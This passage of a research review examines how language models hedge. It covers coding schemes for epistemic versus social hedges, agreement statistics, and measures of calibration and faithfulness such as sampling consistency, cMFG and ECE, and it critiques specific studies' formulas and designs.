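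The study covers 225 argumentative essays, 75 each from experts, non-experts and language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The models' essays contained 0.114 performed markers per sentence, or about one every nine sentences. The rate was 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for non-experts, about half the models' rate.

Bakhshi also combines the two kinds in a "genuine-to-performed ratio". If *g* is the number of genuine markers per sentence and *p* the number of performed ones, the formula is:

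ratio = *g* ÷ (*p* + 1)

Adding 1 to *p* prevents division by zero when an essay has no performed markers. But *p* is so small that the denominator is between about 1.06 and 1.11 for the three groups, which makes the score nearly the same as *g* alone.

| Writers | Genuine per sentence | Performed per sentence | Published score | Genuine ÷ performed | Performed share of all markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
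| Experts | 0.283 | 0.057 | 0.267 | 5.0 | 17% |
| Non-experts | 0.182 | 0.058 | 0.172 | 3.1 | 24% |
| Models | 0.242 | 0.114 | 0.217 | 2.1 | 32% |

Models rank above non-experts on the published score, but below them if the group averages are divided directly. The formula also undermines Bakhshi's statement that a score above 1 means genuine markers outweigh performed ones. An essay would need more than one genuine marker per sentence to reach 1. All three groups score below 0.3, even though genuine markers outnumber performed ones at least two to one in each.

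The direct figures are ratios of averages, which could differ from the average of each essay's ratio. The published gap between models and non-experts was also not statistically significant (p = .055), so neither order is firmly established. A better measure would be the performed share of all markers, which is defined for any essay with at least one marker.

The doubled rate of performed markers does not depend on the formula, but there are other reasons to treat it with caution. A language model did the labelling, and Bakhshi did not formally check its labels against human coders' labels. The prompts also told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers never received. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it might equally have increased it, since a model can easily comply by remarking that a question "admits no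 easy answers".

More fundamentally, the study categorizes hedges by their wording. It counts "probably" as genuine even if the model had no doubt about the claim, and it also counts "certainly" and "must" as genuine. It counts "It depends on how one defines causation" as performed, although the statement is often true and the next sentence may give the definitions. The study doesn't measure the models' confidence, so "genuine" cannot mean that the doubt was real. "Performed" does not mean social, either. An essay on consciousness has no particular reader whose feelings need sparing, and its vague remarks about complexity look more like a way for the writer to avoid taking a position.

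### A procedure for labelling function

A coder can get closer to a hedge's function by asking what would make it unnecessary. Suppose a user is writing a family history, in which a great-grandfather sails to New York on the Lusitania in 1916. The user asks a chatbot to review the page, and it replies:

> He probably left from Liverpool. I think the date may be wrong, because the Lusitania sank in 1915. You might want to check the passenger lists. The opening is perhaps a little long.

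The coder first removes anything that only looks like a hedge, such as "just" meaning "only", and groups words that weaken the same claim, such as "I think" and "may". That leaves four hedges. For each one, the coder asks:

1. Could a probability replace the hedge without changing the point of the sentence?
2. Would the writer keep the hedge when addressing someone with no stake in the matter, such as an archivist?
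3. Would the writer keep it after learning the answer for certain?
4. Does the sentence criticise or advise the reader?

| Hedge | Probability fits? | Kept for the archivist? | Kept once certain? | Criticises or advises? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably left from Liverpool" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Epistemic |
| "I think the date may be wrong" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| "You might want to check" | No | No | Yes | Yes | Social |
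| "perhaps a little long" | No | No | Yes | Yes | Social |

The label depends on the answers to the questions about the archivist and about certainty. These questions vary the reader and the writer's certainty, as Clelland and Haigh did in their letters. An epistemic hedge stays when the reader changes but goes once the writer is certain, and a social hedge does the reverse. The label is "both" if the hedge would stay after either change on its own, because doubt and tact are each enough to keep it. The label is also "both" if either change on its own would remove the hedge, because the writer then needed both reasons to use it.

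The other two questions are checks. If it makes no sense to give the claim a probability, the hedge is unlikely to express doubt, and if the sentence neither criticises nor advises, there may be nothing to soften. When the answers conflict, the coder should write "unclear" instead of guessing. A stock warning such as "This may not apply in your situation" is an exception. It would remain after both changes, but the coder should label it social and note that it protects the speaker.

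The sentence about the date shows why the label "both" is necessary. The Lusitania could not have carried anyone in 1916, so the page must contain a mistake, but the family might have misremembered the ship instead of the year. So the doubt is real, and the chatbot would have reason to express it to an archivist too. But the chatbot is also correcting the user's work, and might well keep "I think" to be polite even if a ticket proved that the date was wrong.

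"Perhaps a little long" is harder to label. The chatbot could be unsure what length the user wants, and a coder who thinks so might choose "both". "A little" also softens the criticism by changing what it claims, as "sort of" changes a description.

Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind these questions, but the procedure as a whole, including its "both" and "unclear" labels, is a proposal. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) offers some support for the question about probability. Five people rated how much confidence various sentences expressed, from 0 to 100. Their ratings for "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" ranged from 45 to 65, so readers can replace a factual hedge with a rough number.

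People can also assign a percentage to a tactful hedge. Students in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's study readily did so for hedged criticisms such as "You have possibly made a big mistake". Being able to put a number on a hedge is therefore weak evidence that it expresses doubt, and should not decide the label by itself.

The question about the archivist relies on the idea that hedging depends on the reader. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people hedged more when speaking to someone of higher status, such as a manager or teacher. But in Clelland and Haigh's letters, hedging depended far more on the writer's certainty than on the reader. The question about certainty therefore has better support, and coders may overestimate the difference an archivist would make. No one has tested whether a coder can predict either effect from a finished text.

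The question about criticism and advice is probably the easiest to answer. Raphalen and colleagues already had labels for the tutors' instructions and feedback, and used them to help their classifiers find hedges.

### Checking agreement between coders

Two coders should label the same hedges independently, and both should see the user's message as well as the answer. Abulimiti and colleagues gave their annotators the four previous turns of the conversation, and the annotators reached an alpha above .7 on the simpler question of whether a turn contained a hedge. Agreement on function will probably be lower.

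Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who guess will sometimes choose the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 100 hedges and agree on 70. Each labels 50 hedges epistemic, 30 social and 20 both. By chance, they would agree on a proportion of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38), or about .52, which is only moderate agreement.

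It helps to split the labels into two yes-or-no judgements, one about doubt and one about tact, and to calculate kappa for each. If one coder chooses "epistemic" and the other "both", they agree that the hedge expresses doubt and disagree only about tact. If one chooses "epistemic" and the other "social", recording "both" as a compromise would be a mistake, because that label is for a hedge with two functions and neither coder found two.

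Kappa can also understate agreement when nearly all items belong to one category. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check whether 100 edited stories contained the intended change. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98, so they agreed 98% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.00. Chance agreement was also 98%, because both said yes almost every time. This could also happen with answers to trivia questions if nearly every hedge in them is epistemic. An audit should therefore include advice and criticism as well as factual answers, and report kappa together with the raw agreement and the number of hedges given each label.

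Once the human coders agree reasonably well, their labels can be used to test a cheaper classifier or model judge. The test should report precision and recall separately for each label, because if most hedges are epistemic, a judge could mislabel every social hedge and still have a high overall score.

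## Measuring whether hedges follow the model's confidence

A coder who labels a hedge epistemic infers from the text that the writer was unsure. Checking that inference for a chatbot requires an estimate of the model's intrinsic confidence that does not depend on its wording. Clelland and Haigh could tell their letter writers to be certain or uncertain, but a researcher usually has to work with the confidence a model already has. The researcher can, however, ask a model the same question 20 times and get 20 answers, each generated without access to the others. This would fail with people because they would remember their earlier answers.

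### Estimating intrinsic confidence

The standard estimate is sampling consistency, the share of repeated answers that do not contradict the claim. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, estimated it for 16 models as follows:

1. The model answers a question, for example with "I think the bridge opened in 1932."
2. A second model, acting as judge, extracts the claim without its hedge: "The bridge opened in 1932."
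3. The first model answers the same question 20 more times.
4. The judge compares the claim with each new answer. It gives a score of 0 if they are consistent, 1 if they are inconsistent, and 0.5 if neither applies.
5. The confidence is 1 minus the average of the 20 scores.

Suppose 13 of the new answers say 1932, four give another year and three give no date. The average score is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 0.275, so the confidence is about 0.73. An earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), used a simpler rule that counts only contradictions. Under that rule, the three answers without a date don't lower the confidence, which is 1 − 4 ÷ 20 = 0.80.

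Judges make these comparisons reliably. When Yona, Aharoni and Geva scored 100 examples themselves, their confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with the judge's. But 20 answers give only a rough score for any one question. If a model would agree with its claim 75% of the time in the long run, its score will often fall anywhere between 0.65 and 0.85. That is precise enough for averages over thousands of answers, but not for judging whether a single "probably" matches the model's confidence.

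A consistent answer can also be false. A model that has learned the wrong date for the bridge may repeat it all 20 times. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites several studies that found such errors and calls them "honest mistakes". These errors matter a great deal to the user, but they don't make sampling consistency a worse measure of the model's confidence.

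A model's answers can also vary for reasons other than uncertainty. When asked when "the war" ended, a model may answer about a different war each time, even if it would consistently give the correct date for any war named in the question. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore tried to leave out ambiguous questions.

Confidence is harder to measure in feedback and advice, where social hedges are most likely. Suppose a model tells a user that the second paragraph of an essay is too long. It then reviews the essay 20 more times, repeating the criticism in six reviews and not mentioning the paragraph in the other 14. Its confidence is 0.65 by the rule in *MetaFaith* and 1 by the earlier rule. Neither figure measures how firmly the model would hold the opinion if asked about that paragraph. Researchers have mostly applied the method to short questions with one right answer, which require little tact.

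Another way to estimate confidence is to multiply the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, which gives the probability of the whole answer. This product falls as answers get longer, since ten tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.35. It also covers only one wording, while the model's confidence is divided among equivalent ones, such as "1932" and "in 1932". Adding "probably" changes the product even if the model is no less sure of the date, so the estimate depends on the wording.

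A method called P(True) avoids some of these problems. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". This still requires token probabilities, which some services do not supply. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any service, but the percentage is also generated text and may be no more trustworthy than the hedge.

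Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier usually trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Yona, Geva and Matias point to several studies in which probes generalised poorly. A probe trained on correctness also measures something other than confidence, because it might learn to flag errors that the model repeats with high confidence.

### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

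Any confidence estimate can be good or bad in several ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers over many answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers in which it has 0.7 confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Yona, Geva and Matias give the example of a model that has a confidence of 0.6 in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers. A chatbot that began every answer with "probably" would have the same defect.

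The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The model with 0.6 confidence in everything also scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

In the studies that Yona, Geva and Matias reviewed, confidence estimates mostly had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. To see what this means in practice, they simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of the correct answers still had to be withheld.

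They conclude that a model should usually give the doubtful answer and say that it is doubtful. This helps only if the hedges are faithful, meaning that the certainty the model's words express matches its intrinsic confidence in the same claim. Unlike calibration, faithfulness applies to a single answer, and it doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. If a bridge opened in 1934 but a model gives 1932 every time, "The bridge opened in 1932" is false but faithful. "The bridge probably opened in 1932" would have served the user better, but only by luck, because the hedge would not have reflected the model's confidence.

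Yona, Geva and Matias argue that faithfulness is also the more attainable goal. A model may have no way to detect that a date it learned is wrong, but it already contains information about how consistently it gives that date. They acknowledge the opposing view that models represent the truth internally and researchers only need better probes to extract it. Even if that view is correct, researchers would still have to make the model's wording reflect that signal.

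There is evidence that faithfulness and calibration don't reliably improve together in real models. Liu and colleagues correlated faithfulness with calibration error across datasets. For nine of the 16 models, the correlation was between -0.25 and 0.25. For GPT-4o-Mini and four versions of Tulu3, it was between 0.30 and 0.58, meaning that these models' words tended to be more faithful on the datasets where their confidence was a worse guide to accuracy. Improving a model's calibration therefore may not make its hedges more faithful.

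### Scoring faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced the faithfulness score that most later studies use. It compares confidence with decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give a claim judging only from how the answer words it. A judge model estimates decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. A plain statement gets about 1 and "probably" about 0.7. The score for an answer is:

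faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all its claims

For example, a model might answer, "The bridge crosses the Tyne. It probably opened in 1932." If the model's confidence is 1.0 in the river and 0.8 in the date, the gaps are 0 and 0.1. Their average is 0.05, so the answer scores 0.95.

The score falls when a model's wording is more or less decisive than its confidence warrants, so a tactful hedge lowers it. Suppose a model has 0.95 confidence that a paragraph is too long and writes "Perhaps the second paragraph could be shorter", with a decisiveness of 0.5. The gap is 0.45 and the score is 0.55. If the model bluntly states a date in which it has only 0.55 confidence, it gets the same score. A low score alone therefore does not establish that a model presents guesses as fact, because polite hedging can also cause it.

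Averaging faithfulness over a whole dataset can give a high score to a model that never hedges. Such a model has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which might be 0.9 on easy questions. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore proposed the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, averages the faithfulness within each bin, and then averages across the bins. A bin with a few low-confidence answers then counts as much as a bin with many high-confidence ones.

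They give 0.5 as the baseline, meaning the score of a model whose wording ignores its confidence. That is correct for a model that states everything plainly. But there are other ways to ignore confidence, and the formula gives them higher scores. These are the results when answers are spread evenly over the ten bins:

| Wording, whatever the confidence | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim is plain | 1 | 0.50 |
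| The strength varies at random | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Every claim has "probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Every claim has a marker that suggests even odds | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A chatbot that hedged every sentence out of habit would score as more faithful than one that never hedged, even though its hedges would carry no information about its confidence. Scores between 0.5 and 0.75 are hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

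Most published scores are in or below that range. Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models from Google and OpenAI on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told them to hedge if they were uncertain, the best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of obscure questions. A model that said "probably" in every answer would score slightly higher. The researchers also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best results and found only a weak relationship, which is better evidence of unfaithful hedging than the scores themselves.

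Newer models did not do much better in *MetaFaith*. Averaged over ten datasets, its 16 models scored between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were not asked to hedge. With the best of several simple requests to hedge for each dataset, they scored between 0.50 and 0.62.

Some individual scores were much lower, including the 0.00 that Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both received on questions about whether a given answer contained a made-up fact. If each answer makes one claim and the answers are spread evenly over the confidence bins, the score can't fall below about 0.25, however the answers are worded. Some bins must therefore have had few or no answers, so the 0.5 baseline doesn't apply either. Comparing datasets requires the number of answers in each bin as well as the final score.

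The same caution applies to a comparison of confidence estimates in *MetaFaith*. For four models told to hedge on PopQA, the cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.59 with sampling consistency. It was between 0.43 and 0.52 when the models instead gave four guesses with a percentage for each, and as low as 0.07 with P(True). Liu and colleagues had seen similar results in early experiments, and used sampling consistency for the main study. That choice is reasonable, but an estimate's agreement with a model's words cannot prove that the estimate is right, because the researchers wanted to find out whether the words match the model's confidence.

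### Whether each marker has a stable value

Decisiveness depends on what hedges mean to people, but a model could use them differently and still be consistent. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9, a reader who knew this could infer its confidence from the word. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan tested whether models' hedges consistently match their own confidence, even if people use those hedges differently.

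They defined the marker internal confidence of a word or phrase as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it:

marker internal confidence = sum of the model's confidence in each sentence with the marker ÷ number of such sentences

Each value is specific to one marker, one model and one dataset. If GPT-5 writes "likely" in three answers to science questions, with confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the value of "likely" for GPT-5 on those questions is 0.8.

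Liu and Cohan calculated these values for 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families. The 11 datasets included obscure facts, school science, common misconceptions and logical inference. A judge extracted the markers and merged close variants, such as "possible" and "possibly". The researchers discarded sentences with more than one marker, ignored markers that a model used fewer than ten times, and treated the absence of any hedge as a marker in its own right. They then calculated seven measures:

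| What the measure captures | Lowest and highest of the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when a marker's value predicts confidence in new sentences from the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| The same error for sentences from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| How much one marker's value varies between datasets (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| How far apart different markers are within one dataset (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.08 to 0.29 |
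| Whether markers keep the same order from one dataset to another (rank correlation) | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Whether a marker's value is higher on datasets where the model is more accurate (correlation) | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| Whether a marker's value is higher on datasets with a higher cMFG (correlation) | −0.66 to 0.68 |

For every model, the error was larger across datasets than within one; for GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned how much confidence GPT-5's "likely" indicates on science questions could not safely assume it indicates the same on history questions.

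The values for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, show why. These are some of them:

| Marker | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Hard short questions (SimpleQA) | Spotting made-up facts (HaluEval) | School science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "presumably" | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| "might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
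| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model's confidence was higher when it wrote "possibly" in an answer about school science than when it wrote "probably" in an answer about an obscure film. Its confidence mostly follows how easy the questions are, so a user who does not know how hard a topic is for the model cannot tell from either word how confident it is.

The markers' values also lie close together within a dataset. On PopQA, the gap between "probably" and "possibly" is 0.16, about the same as the standard deviation of each, so the model was more confident in many claims hedged with "possibly" than in many hedged with "probably". Liu and Cohan checked whether the values were close because easy questions left little doubt to express, and found that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task. Larger models had more stable values across datasets, but not more distinct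 ones. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the error across datasets fell from 0.26 to 0.13, and the spread between markers fell from 0.24 to 0.17.

Markers kept much the same order from one dataset to the next, but most of this stability came from sentences without a hedge. With those sentences included, the rank correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. When Liu and Cohan removed them, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, including from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash.

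A single consistent item can have this much influence because a model uses only a few markers often enough to compare. Suppose a model has four hedges and its unhedged sentences always rank highest in confidence. Even if the order of the four hedges were random on each dataset, the expected rank correlation over all five items would be 0.5.

So for most of these models, the presence of a hedge is a fairly dependable signal, but the choice of hedge is a poor one. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception. It ordered its hedges more consistently once the unhedged sentences were removed, with the correlation rising from 0.68 to 0.80. Qwen3-32B was a partial exception. Its overall order was unstable, but its value for "probably" was higher than its value for "possibly" on all 11 datasets, so it seems to preserve some familiar contrasts while changing the order of the markers in between.

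The study's prompt asked for hedges, which limits what the results can show about politeness. Liu and Cohan describe the prompt as asking for markers when the model is uncertain, but it also tells the model to "provide only your hedged answer". Qwen3-32B wrote "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide", although its confidence in that claim was 1.00. The hedge doesn't protect anyone's feelings, and the simplest explanation for "likely" is that the model was following instructions. The study therefore provides little evidence about the social hedges that models use without being asked, and none about how often they use them.

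The judge's task is another possible source of error. In *MetaFaith* the judge received the claim without its hedge, but here it received the whole sentence. One of Qwen3-32B's answers was "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia", again with a confidence of 1.00. The 20 new answers may all have named Belgrade, or they may have expressed the same uncertainty, which a judge could also call consistent. Weak hedges are also hard to contradict, since "might have been born in Belgrade" is arguably compatible with an answer that names another city. If judges reasoned this way, they would have raised the values of the weakest markers and made all the markers look more alike. Repeating the analysis with the hedges removed would show whether this happened.

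### Hedges without a request

People using a chatbot rarely tell it to hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models with only the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely". They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one without the detail that identifies its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

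Two of the researchers coded the wording of each answer. They counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges and found them in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. The share of wrong answers with no hedge was 75.3% overall, and ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

Hedges gave some warning of errors, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But by these rates only about one answer in six was hedged, so a user who checked every hedged answer and trusted the rest would have caught about a quarter of the errors.

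The AUROC was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The two hedging rates explain this result. For a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the chance that only the wrong one has a hedge is 0.247 × 0.889, or about 0.22. The chance that only the right one does is 0.753 × 0.111, or about 0.08. The remaining 70% of pairs are ties, mostly because neither answer has a hedge. Counting each tie as half gives 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The published figure differs slightly because the coding also had a level for emphatic words such as "definitely".

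Yona, Geva and Matias found that estimates of intrinsic confidence usually reach 0.70 to 0.85. The gap suggests that models have information about which answers are doubtful and leave most of it out of their wording, but it is only suggestive because the models and questions were different. Sadi and colleagues planned to ask each question repeatedly but did not, so they have no measure of intrinsic confidence and cannot say how many of the unhedged errors came from models that were sure of the wrong answer and had no doubt to report.

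To answer an incomplete question, such as which tribe "this chief" led, a model has to guess who the chief was. Yet wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), and the difference was not statistically significant. It seems unlikely that the models were equally sure in both cases, although a model that settled on the same chief every time would look confident when measured by sampling consistency.

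The figures also depend on the coding scheme, and a stricter or looser definition of a hedge could change the 75.3% considerably. Sadi and colleagues put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" answers contained what most linguists would call a hedge. The two coders at first agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.498, but agreed perfectly after they reread the definitions and scored the column again.

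The study also doesn't show why 11.1% of right answers were hedged. Some were surely lucky guesses that warranted doubt. Others may have been hedged out of habit. Politeness is a less likely reason, because questions of this kind seldom call for it.

### When one marker has two functions

All of these measures treat each use of a marker alike. That could hide a pattern that only becomes visible once coders have labelled the hedges by function. Suppose a model writes "perhaps" five times:

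| Use of "perhaps" | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Doubt about a date | 0.40 |
| Doubt about a name | 0.40 |
| Doubt about a place | 0.40 |
| Tact about a weak paragraph | 0.95 |
| Tact about a mistake in a sum | 0.95 |

The marker internal confidence is (3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.95) ÷ 5 = 0.62, which is far above the model's confidence when it expressed doubt (0.40) and far below its confidence when it was being tactful (0.95).

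Mixing doubtful and tactful uses could narrow the gaps between markers. If the same model used "probably" only for claims with a confidence of about 0.70, the average for "perhaps" would be 0.30 lower counting only the uses that express doubt, but just 0.08 lower with the tactful uses included. Mixing could also make a marker's average vary across tasks, even if the model expressed doubt the same way in each. The average for "perhaps" would be 0.51 if one in five uses were tactful and 0.84 if four in five were.

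This is a hypothesis, and Liu and Cohan's data offer little support for it so far. The five uses in the example have a standard deviation of 0.27. For Qwen3-32B, the reported standard deviations for each marker were 0.24 or less, apart from one figure of 0.97 that must be a misprint, since values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation that large. Part of this spread comes from sampling only 20 answers. So the markers in that study probably did not combine two such different uses, which makes sense because the questions were factual and there was nothing to soften. If mixing matters, it should matter in feedback and advice, where nobody has yet measured marker internal confidence.

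A test would need both kinds of task. Coders would label each hedge by function without seeing the model's confidence, so the scores could not influence the labels. The researcher would then calculate separate values for the epistemic and social uses of each marker. If the hypothesis is right, the epistemic values should be further apart than the combined ones and change less between tasks, while the social values should be high for almost every marker. If the epistemic values are just as close together as the combined ones, the model does not distinguish between its words for doubt, and politeness does not explain why the values are so close.

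## Testing whether the social setting changes the hedging

Social hedges depend on the listener, so a researcher can test for them by asking a model the same question in two settings. For example, the user could be a stranger with no stake in the answer in one setting and someone who wrote a book that the answer proves wrong in the other. If the model hedges more to the writer but its intrinsic confidence is the same in both settings, the extra hedges are social.

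Clelland and Haigh used letters to test people in much the same way, but they needed different writers for each version of the letter, whereas one model can answer every version of a question.

### Who is asking

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, tested six commercial models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R+, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium) in nine settings, using 250 questions from TriviaQA, a widely used trivia dataset. In the neutral setting, the model only had to answer as accurately as it could. In the other eight, it answered as an employee speaking to a boss, a student to a teacher, a citizen to a monarch, a suspect to an interrogator, a scientist to a conference audience, a friend to a friend, a parent to a child, or a child to a parent.

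In the neutral setting, most models either left out their confidence or expressed it in one form, as words or as a percentage. In strict hierarchies, such as citizen and monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms, although the instructions told them to pick one.

This looks like deference, but it does not establish that the models hedged more to a monarch, because the comparison between settings counts expressions of confidence as well as hedges. The list of verbal markers includes "certainly", "of course" and "without a doubt" as well as "perhaps" and "I could be wrong". A citizen who tells the monarch that the answer is certainly Paris is therefore counted as using a marker.

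The roles also came with motives. The employee wants to impress the boss by being thorough, the suspect wants to avoid suspicion, and the friend always tries to be supportive. An employee might add a percentage to look thorough, whatever the boss's rank. Each role changes the speaker as well as the listener. A model playing a child may hedge because children know less than their parents, in which case it would be portraying doubt rather than tact.

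A cleaner experiment would give the model no role or motive, leave uncertainty out of the instructions, and change only the information the model gets about the user. Ulmer and colleagues suggested percentages and hedges to the models in every setting, so they measured how roles change the response to that suggestion. Their models are also old by late-2026 standards, since even Mistral Medium dates from May 2025. Their experiment is good evidence that a role could change how those models expressed confidence, but much weaker evidence about how a current chatbot responds to its own users.

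### Calibration in different roles

Ulmer and colleagues also checked whether the expressions of confidence matched the accuracy of the answers. The match varied drastically between settings, even though the questions were identical. For percentages, they used the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

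ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average stated confidence|

Suppose a model states its confidence as a percentage in 100 answers. In 60 of them it states 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 0.20. In the other 40 it states 60% and is right 55% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Ulmer and colleagues, whose tests also compared school and university subjects, found errors of up to 44%.

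Expected calibration error (ECE) cannot identify polite hedging, because it ignores whether stated confidence is above or below accuracy. A modest person who states 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time has the same ECE as a boastful one who states 90% and is right 70% of the time. Average stated confidence minus accuracy would distinguish them, because it is negative for the modest person and positive for the boastful one.

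The ECE also covers only answers that contain a percentage, and the settings changed how many answers contained one. Suppose a model gave percentages only on easy questions in the neutral setting but on all questions in the monarch setting. Its ECE could change even if it would have given the same percentage for any particular question in both settings. A fair comparison would use only the questions that received a percentage in both settings.

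For words, the researchers used Yule's Y, a measure of association between two yes-or-no properties. Here the properties are whether the answer is right and whether its marker is a strengthener, such as "certainly", or a weakener, such as "maybe". The standard formula is:

Y = (√(SR × WW) − √(SW × WR)) ÷ (√(SR × WW) + √(SW × WR))

SR and SW are the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and WR and WW are the same counts for answers with a weakener. Y is 1 if strengtheners appear only with right answers and weakeners only with wrong ones, and −1 if the pattern is reversed.

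The formula printed in the paper pairs the counts differently. It multiplies WW by WR and SW by SR, which can reverse the result. Take these invented counts:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthener | 64 | 16 |
| Weakener | 9 | 25 |

The markers are informative, since 80% of the answers with a strengthener are right, compared with only 26% of those with a weakener. The standard formula gives (40 − 12) ÷ (40 + 12) = 0.54. The printed formula gives (15 − 32) ÷ (15 + 32) = −0.36, and it gives 0 ÷ 0 when the markers are used perfectly. The paper's description of what 1 and −1 mean fits the standard formula, so the printed formula is probably a misprint and not a mistake in the calculations.

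Even the correct formula can give a perfect score to a model that often hedges right answers, perhaps from tact. If a model uses 50 strengtheners, all in right answers, and 41 weakeners, 40 of them in right answers, Y is still 1 because SW is 0. Ulmer and colleagues report that some models reached perfect use in some contexts, but a score of 1 may result from a single empty cell in the table.

### How unwelcome the answer is

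Answers to trivia questions seldom hurt anyone's feelings, so a stronger test changes how welcome the answer is. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) does this with feedback. In its scenarios, someone who has, for example, given a presentation or written a poem asks another person for an opinion. The scenario states that person's true opinion on a scale from zero to three hearts, so a softened reply cannot come from doubt about the opinion. Most scenarios also state a goal, which is to be informative, to be kind, or both, and the rest state none. The 13 situations, four ratings and four versions of the goal make 208 scenarios.

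In the first experiment, models chose from eight replies that combined "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The correlation between their choices and those of people in an earlier study was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. When the rating was zero hearts and the goal was to be both informative and kind, people and the best open model preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad". People often switched to "It was bad" when the goal was only to inform, but models sometimes kept the softer wording.

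When given no goal, GPT-4o chose almost exactly as it did when told to be informative (correlation 0.99), while Llama 3.3 70B's choices were closest to those it made when told to be both informative and kind (0.80). The default amount of tact therefore depends on the model, and a finding about one model can't be assumed to carry over to another.

The second experiment let people and models write their own replies. A group of 156 people wrote 624 replies, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, told to be brief, wrote another 624 in total. Other people preferred the model's reply to the human one in 66% of comparisons. Zhao and Hawkins then labelled the politeness strategies in every reply. Both groups used more positive politeness, such as compliments, as the rating rose. When people had good news to give, they also used less negative politeness, the category that includes hedges,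 apologies and indirect requests, but the models kept using it.

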